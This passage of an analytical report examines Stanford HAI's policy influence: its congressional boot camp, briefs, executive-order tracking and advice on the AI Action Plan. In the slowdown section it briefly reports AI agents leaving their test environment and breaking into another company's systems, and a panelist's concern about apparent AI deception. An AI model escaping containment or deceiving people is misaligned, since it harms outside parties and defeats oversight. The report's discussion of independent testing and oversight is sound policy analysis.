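But they also make it hard to accept that HAI only supplies knowledge. A tax on data is a policy proposal, and at the same event the dean of Stanford's education school said the federal government must promote universal broadband. The 2026 booklet opens with a letter in which Landay, Li and Wald tell staff that American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". HAI itself advocates for that investment, and some of the readers worked for sponsors of the bill that would advance it. Staff should probably watch for the university's interests at least as closely as for Nvidia's, because a chief executive's interests are easier to spot.

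### Whether the boot camp has changed any law

There is no public evidence that attending the boot camp has changed a bill, though HAI's founders clearly hoped it would. In the 2022 booklet, Li and Etchemendy asked staff to take the lessons back to Washington "to shape and guide legislation". A year later, HAI cited the growth in applications, praise from a House Judiciary Committee lawyer, and the careers of former participants as evidence of success. Wald said that one person from the first year had joined Biden's cabinet and that others had leadership jobs at OSTP and at NIST, the federal standards agency. These appointments are good signs that HAI picks people who become influential, but they are little evidence of what the course taught them.

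Later support for AI bills from offices that sent staff to the boot camp is weak evidence of the camp's influence, because offices that already care about AI are the most likely to send someone. The House science committee unanimously approved the CREATE AI Act ten months after three of its staffers attended the 2025 boot camp, but it had already approved an earlier version in September 2024. Obernolte, too, had introduced the current bill more than a year before his aide appeared on the 2026 list.

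HAI could test the boot camp better by comparing the staff it admits with similar applicants it turns away, since far more people apply than it can accept. A year later, it could ask both groups what they know and what they have worked on. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The boot camp probably makes staff better informed and gives HAI useful contacts, but its effect on legislation is unknown.

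### Testimony to Congress

Testimony is more public than the boot camp. HAI puts recordings of some boot camp sessions online, but journalists at the 2023 course could attend only the closing events and could not name congressional aides in their reports.

HAI's professors give its testimony to Congress. Li has appeared before both the House and the Senate, according to her biography in the 2026 booklet. HAI's website lists her testimony before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees how federal agencies work. Reich and Ho have also testified.

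Wald has probably never testified before Congress. His biography in the same booklet doesn't mention any testimony, even though it covers his publications, his fellowships and his part in founding the boot camp. This fits his role at HAI. Committees usually want a witness who has done the research, and Wald's job has been to bring such people to their attention.

### The brief on world models

In July 2026, Wald and Li wrote a policy brief on governing world models, systems that predict how a physical environment will change. A robot can use these predictions to choose its next movement, so a bad prediction could lead it to injure someone.

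Li is an obvious choice of co-author because she knows the subject well, but she also has a business interest in it as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which builds world models. Rules on testing, liability or exports could affect what the company can sell and how much it has to spend before selling it. HAI could not easily have drawn on her expertise without involving her business interest, because both come from the same work.

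Li's biography in HAI's boot camp booklet, printed a month after the brief, openly lists her position at World Labs. But the 2025 syllabus gave only her Stanford titles for a dinner about AI innovation, while identifying Friar as an OpenAI executive. A policy brief should include this information itself, because an aide may receive the brief without a biography. HAI set a good precedent in its 2021 white paper on the NAIRR, which listed the authors' corporate ties in the same document as their recommendations.

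## Positions on federal AI bills and executive orders

Beyond the NAIRR, HAI has rarely taken a clear institutional position on federal AI legislation, but its staff and professors have taken many in their own names. Since 2022 they have checked whether agencies followed executive orders, proposed new research institutions and advised the White House on its AI plan. HAI publishes this work but does not necessarily endorse it. For example, the 2024 brief by Klyman and colleagues carries a notice that its views are those of its authors, even though they included Wald and Li, then an HAI co-director.

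### Checking whether agencies followed earlier orders

In December 2022, Stanford HAI and RegLab, Daniel Ho's laboratory, published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a study of whether the government was carrying out its existing AI rules. Christie Lawrence, a student of law and public policy, was the lead author. The study covered two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Among other things, these measures required agencies to list their uses of AI and identify any powers they had to regulate it.

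Lawrence and her colleagues split the three documents into separate requirements and looked for evidence that agencies had met each one. They searched more than 200 federal agencies for the lists of AI uses and regulatory powers. They called their findings "sobering", according to Stanford HAI's summary page, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Agencies had carried out the requirements weakly and inconsistently, and it was often hard to tell whether they had acted at all.

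In this study, an agency that finished a task without announcing it would look the same as one that ignored it. This limitation matters less when the task was to publish something. The scholars mainly recommended better reporting and tracking, which would also have made their work easier to check.

Stanford HAI's researchers later wrote in *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) that Congress had responded to the study's criticisms, and to growing press attention, by holding hearings and asking agencies for regular updates.

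### A research institute shared with allies

Wald had co-written a more ambitious proposal earlier that year. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (May 2022) called for a Multilateral AI Research Institute that the United States would fund and govern jointly with "like-minded" countries. Wald's seven co-authors included Zhang, Lawrence, Ho and Michael Sellitto, then HAI's deputy director. The idea came from a national commission on AI, which had recommended such an institute in March 2021. Lawrence had worked on that recommendation as a member of the commission's staff.

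The institute would have its own laboratory at an established US university and study both the technology and how to govern it. NSF would lead for the US government, in coordination with the State Department. Member countries would negotiate a founding agreement covering money, research priorities and security.

Zhang and colleagues argued that countries could share the cost of data, computing and skilled staff, as European governments do for the particle physics laboratory CERN. They also cited a Georgetown University analysis of research from ten countries and regions between 2010 and 2019, in which papers with authors from more countries were more likely to be highly cited. However, those international teams may simply have had more money or better-known researchers. The argument about shared costs is stronger, because most universities already could not afford advanced AI research.

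The paper also had a political goal, which was for democracies to show that technology designed around privacy and accountability could be as powerful and profitable as technology that authoritarian governments use for surveillance.

### Tracking Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave Stanford's researchers much more to check. It required agencies to hire AI specialists, write safety guidelines, study the risks to critical infrastructure and start the NAIRR pilot, among many other tasks. It also used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report on powerful models.

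Wald and eight colleagues launched a public tracker of the order less than three weeks later. In Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), they counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies with lead responsibility for at least one. Hiring and keeping AI talent in government accounted for 21 requirements, more than any other issue. About 72% of the requirements had fixed deadlines, nearly all within a year. Lawrence's earlier research found that agencies were considerably more likely to meet requirements with deadlines, or at least to leave public evidence of doing so.

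Wald and his colleagues described the order as "worth celebrating" and said its success would depend on whether agencies carried it out. They also suggested that the order's deadlines might be short because a new president could revoke it.

After 90 days, the White House said agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then. Stanford HAI could verify that 11 were complete and found that eight were in progress. For the other two, it found no conclusive public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet. It couldn't confirm, for instance, the White House's claim that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI.

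HAI's researchers combined the 11 complete requirements with the eight in progress and reported a 90% "success rate". This was generous, because the White House had claimed that the work was finished and the researchers could confirm this for only 52% of the requirements. They accepted that secrecy was reasonable in some cases, such as assessments of weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but not for a transportation working group.

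After 180 days the result was better. Stanford HAI confirmed 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that the White House said agencies had completed on time. These figures measure whether agencies carried out the order, not whether the new guidelines and task forces made AI safer or more useful.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Stanford HAI stopped updating the tracker. HAI had last revised the status of the requirements in June 2024, so there is no final count of how many were met.

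Three days before the revocation, Stanford researchers published another study of how agencies were organizing themselves for AI. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, had commissioned it. Stanford RegLab found that 19 of 24 major agencies had met the deadline to publish plans for complying with the White House's rules on government AI. Of 80 chief AI officers, 45 had documented technology experience outside government, but only a minority of those seemed to have worked mainly on AI. According to FedScoop, the researchers also criticized agencies for requesting too little money for AI.

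The Trump administration later also withdrew the rules behind those plans. The study was still useful because agencies kept their chief AI officers and the new administration had to decide what to do with them.

### Advice to the White House in 2024 and 2025

The December 2024 brief on universities came out between the election and Trump's inauguration. Its main recommendation was more public money for academic AI research. To illustrate the need, Klyman and colleagues noted that Meta announced plans to buy 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week that Princeton announced it would buy 300. They cited Switzerland as a better example because its national supercomputing center had more than 10,000 available to academics.

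Some of the brief's other figures are less convincing. It compared more than $340 billion of AI investment in 2021 with $1.5 billion of US government funding for academic AI research, a ratio of over 225 to 1. This exaggerates the gap, because the investment figure covers companies worldwide while the funding figure covers only one kind of spending by one country. The gap would still be large under any fair comparison.

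The brief also proposed new government-backed research institutions, comparable to the national laboratories, that would provide a "public option" for trustworthy AI. It suggested that well-funded academics could be more neutral advisers on AI policy than companies. This is plausible for product regulation, but less so for university funding, since academics benefit from it.

In February 2025, OSTP asked for suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan. Stanford HAI, Stanford RegLab and Stanford CRFM, the university's center for research on large general-purpose models, replied in March. Wald, Ho and CRFM director Percy Liang were among those who signed the reply, which is the fullest statement of what HAI's policy staff and scholars want from the federal government.

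The signatories wanted the government to protect access to open models. They argued that broad restrictions would not stop China, which was already producing capable models, and would leave other countries more dependent on Chinese models. They favored research into safer ways of sharing models over "rigid liability frameworks" that open developers could not realistically follow. A developer cannot recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so strict liability for everything those users do with it might stop anyone from releasing one.

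They also asked for funding for the NAIRR and listed startups among those who would benefit. In 2022, Ho and King had wanted to keep companies out of it for the first three years.

Their regulatory proposals were mostly about getting information from companies, which would have to disclose more about how they build their models and what the risks are. Companies would also report harmful incidents, as hospitals and manufacturers do for medical devices, so that officials could see patterns across the industry.

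The third proposal was a safe harbor for independent researchers. At present, someone who tries to make a model misbehave to find its flaws may break the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or face legal action. The signatories wanted the government to require companies to protect researchers who act in good faith, and the Justice Department to promise not to prosecute those researchers. HAI had published a brief on the subject, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a month earlier. The proposal is modeled on software security, where companies often pay outsiders to find bugs. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* notes that general-purpose AI has no comparable system of legal protections and rewards.

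### How the Action Plan compared

The White House published its plan in July 2025. Five HAI researchers, not including Wald, analyzed it the next day or soon after in Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025). The table compares the March requests with their findings.

| Request in March 2025 | What the July plan offered |
|---|---|
| Protect access to open models | The strongest federal endorsement of open models so far |
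| Establish and fund the NAIRR | Renewed support, but no clear funding |
| Require developers to disclose more | No such requirement in HAI's analysis |
| Collect reports of harmful incidents | A center for sharing information on cybersecurity threats |
| Protect independent researchers | No safe harbor in HAI's analysis |
| Strengthen chief AI officers and technical expertise | Recognition of the officers' role, with little detail on resources |
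| Help states with voluntary guidance | Instructions to consider states' AI policies when awarding federal money |

HAI's scholars had more success where they agreed with the administration and the technology industry than where they wanted companies to accept new duties. The plan also gave NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, a leading role in testing models. Stanford HAI welcomed this as a move toward evidence-based policy.

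Its researchers were more critical of what the plan left out. They found no clear commitment to protect people from fraud, discrimination, violations of privacy or child sexual exploitation involving AI. About a third of the plan's 103 actions had no lead agency, and none had a timeline. Lawrence had found much the same problems in 2022.

Stanford HAI sent its last major reply of 2025 to OSTP on December 26. It recommended that the government fund "team science", the large mixed research groups that Landay favors, and require publicly funded AI projects to release their software and data (Stanford HAI, 2025). Under the proposal, a consortium of universities, companies and agencies would share computing, data and staff. Stanford's SLAC laboratory was one of the suggested models.

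This reply is closer than the others to an institutional position. All three co-directors signed it with Wald, and it includes one sentence stating that HAI continues to support "codifying and fully funding" the NAIRR. The rest is the view of the eight signatories, one of whom represented Stanford Data Science, which was then separate from HAI.

### Preemption and the House bills

HAI appears to have taken no institutional position on whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state AI laws, which is the biggest argument over AI in Congress. Companies generally prefer one national rule to 50 different ones, while opponents of preemption worry that Congress would block state protections without passing adequate federal ones.

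A passage in the March 2025 reply comes closest to addressing whether federal law should override state AI laws. Stanford CRFM, Stanford RegLab and Stanford HAI wrote that state experiments were valuable but that inconsistent rules could cause uncertainty. They wanted NIST to offer states voluntary guidance "while respecting state autonomy". The passage favors coordination and gives little support for canceling state laws, but it does not cover what Congress should do if coordination fails. When the Action Plan later told agencies to consider state policies when awarding money, HAI reported this in its analysis without objecting.

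HAI also does not appear to have taken a position on the draft AI framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft includes the NAIRR, which HAI supports, but that does not mean HAI supports the rest of the draft.

In 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill for a federal AI security center. HAI's scholars have favored the work such a center would do, and in March 2025 they asked for sustained funding, staff and computing power so that NIST could test models. They have apparently not said whether this bill is the right way to provide those resources.

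HAI's silence on these bills is understandable, because its professors disagree with one another and it wants both parties to keep sending staff to its boot camp. But the silence means that a congressional office deciding how to vote on preemption would learn little about the institute's own view.

### Calls to slow AI down

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

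HAI responded in September with a panel discussion that Wald moderated. The panelists were the physicist Surya Ganguli, the computer scientist Diyi Yang and Rob Reich. Wald began with a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems.

Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports that the three panelists emphasized different problems. Yang said researchers still understood little about the incentives that shape the behavior of large groups of agents. Ganguli thought a new science was needed to study such groups, because studying one model at a time would not reveal how models behave together in large numbers. Reich was most troubled by apparent deception and said there was "genuine cause for concern".

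The panelists' proposals included independent testing, more transparency, public oversight, systems designed for safety from the start, and much more spending on research into how AI behaves. According to HAI's article about the event, competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made a simple pause hard to imagine. Wald asked the questions, so the panel is not evidence of his view, and it did not commit HAI to a position.

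Landay has been more dismissive of the alarm. Stanford HAI promoted a September 2026 San Francisco Examiner article under the headline "Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism". Landay is the institute's director, so his views may indicate where it is heading, but Reich, one of its associate directors, sounded considerably more worried a week later.

### Whether the positions fit together

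Most of these papers recommend public investment in research, openness, and better information about AI systems. None of the main policy papers from 2024 and 2025 recommends that the government license AI developers or pause their work. The papers consistently favor gathering evidence before regulating, as one might expect from a research institute. Many of the recommendations would also directly help academics by giving them public computing resources, open models to study, and legal protection for that research.

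The scholars have not always favored light regulation. They praised Biden's executive order, which required companies to report on powerful AI models. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues warned that a "hands-off" approach to AI could undermine democratic values. By March 2025, Wald and others were writing about protecting Americans "without stifling innovation". Their language had moved toward what a Trump White House would want to read, but their requests had changed less.

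People who want less government involvement would still find the March reply too demanding. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), which answered the same White House request, called for "permissionless" AI development. The Stanford signatories did not answer that group directly, but they argued that modest safeguards make people trust AI and so help companies sell it. They also argued that disclosure could be cheap, citing improved scores on CRFM's own index of how open developers are about their models. The scores show that some companies can disclose more without much trouble, but they are weaker evidence of what a legal requirement would cost a small company with no compliance staff.

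The opposite complaint is that HAI's scholars ask for too little. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in Fortune that AI companies should not evaluate themselves. They wrote that the public knew about the summer's hacking failures only because the companies had disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have found out otherwise. Their article was not about HAI, and they share its scholars' interest in independent scrutiny. But their point exposes a weakness in the safe harbor proposal, which would protect outsiders who test models they can already use but would not show them what happens inside a company. Mandatory incident reporting, which the March reply also requested, would help more if it covered internal tests and someone could check the reports.

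Advocates of a slowdown go further. AI Frontiers published an argument that the United States and China could verify an agreement by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. HAI's scholars have argued that restricting American open models would not hold China back, but that objection doesn't address a proposal in which both countries accept the same limits and inspections. The harder questions are whether either government would let the auditors in and whether the auditors would find every large computing facility. HAI has people who could study both questions, and they could reasonably start with its scholars' work on independent evaluation.
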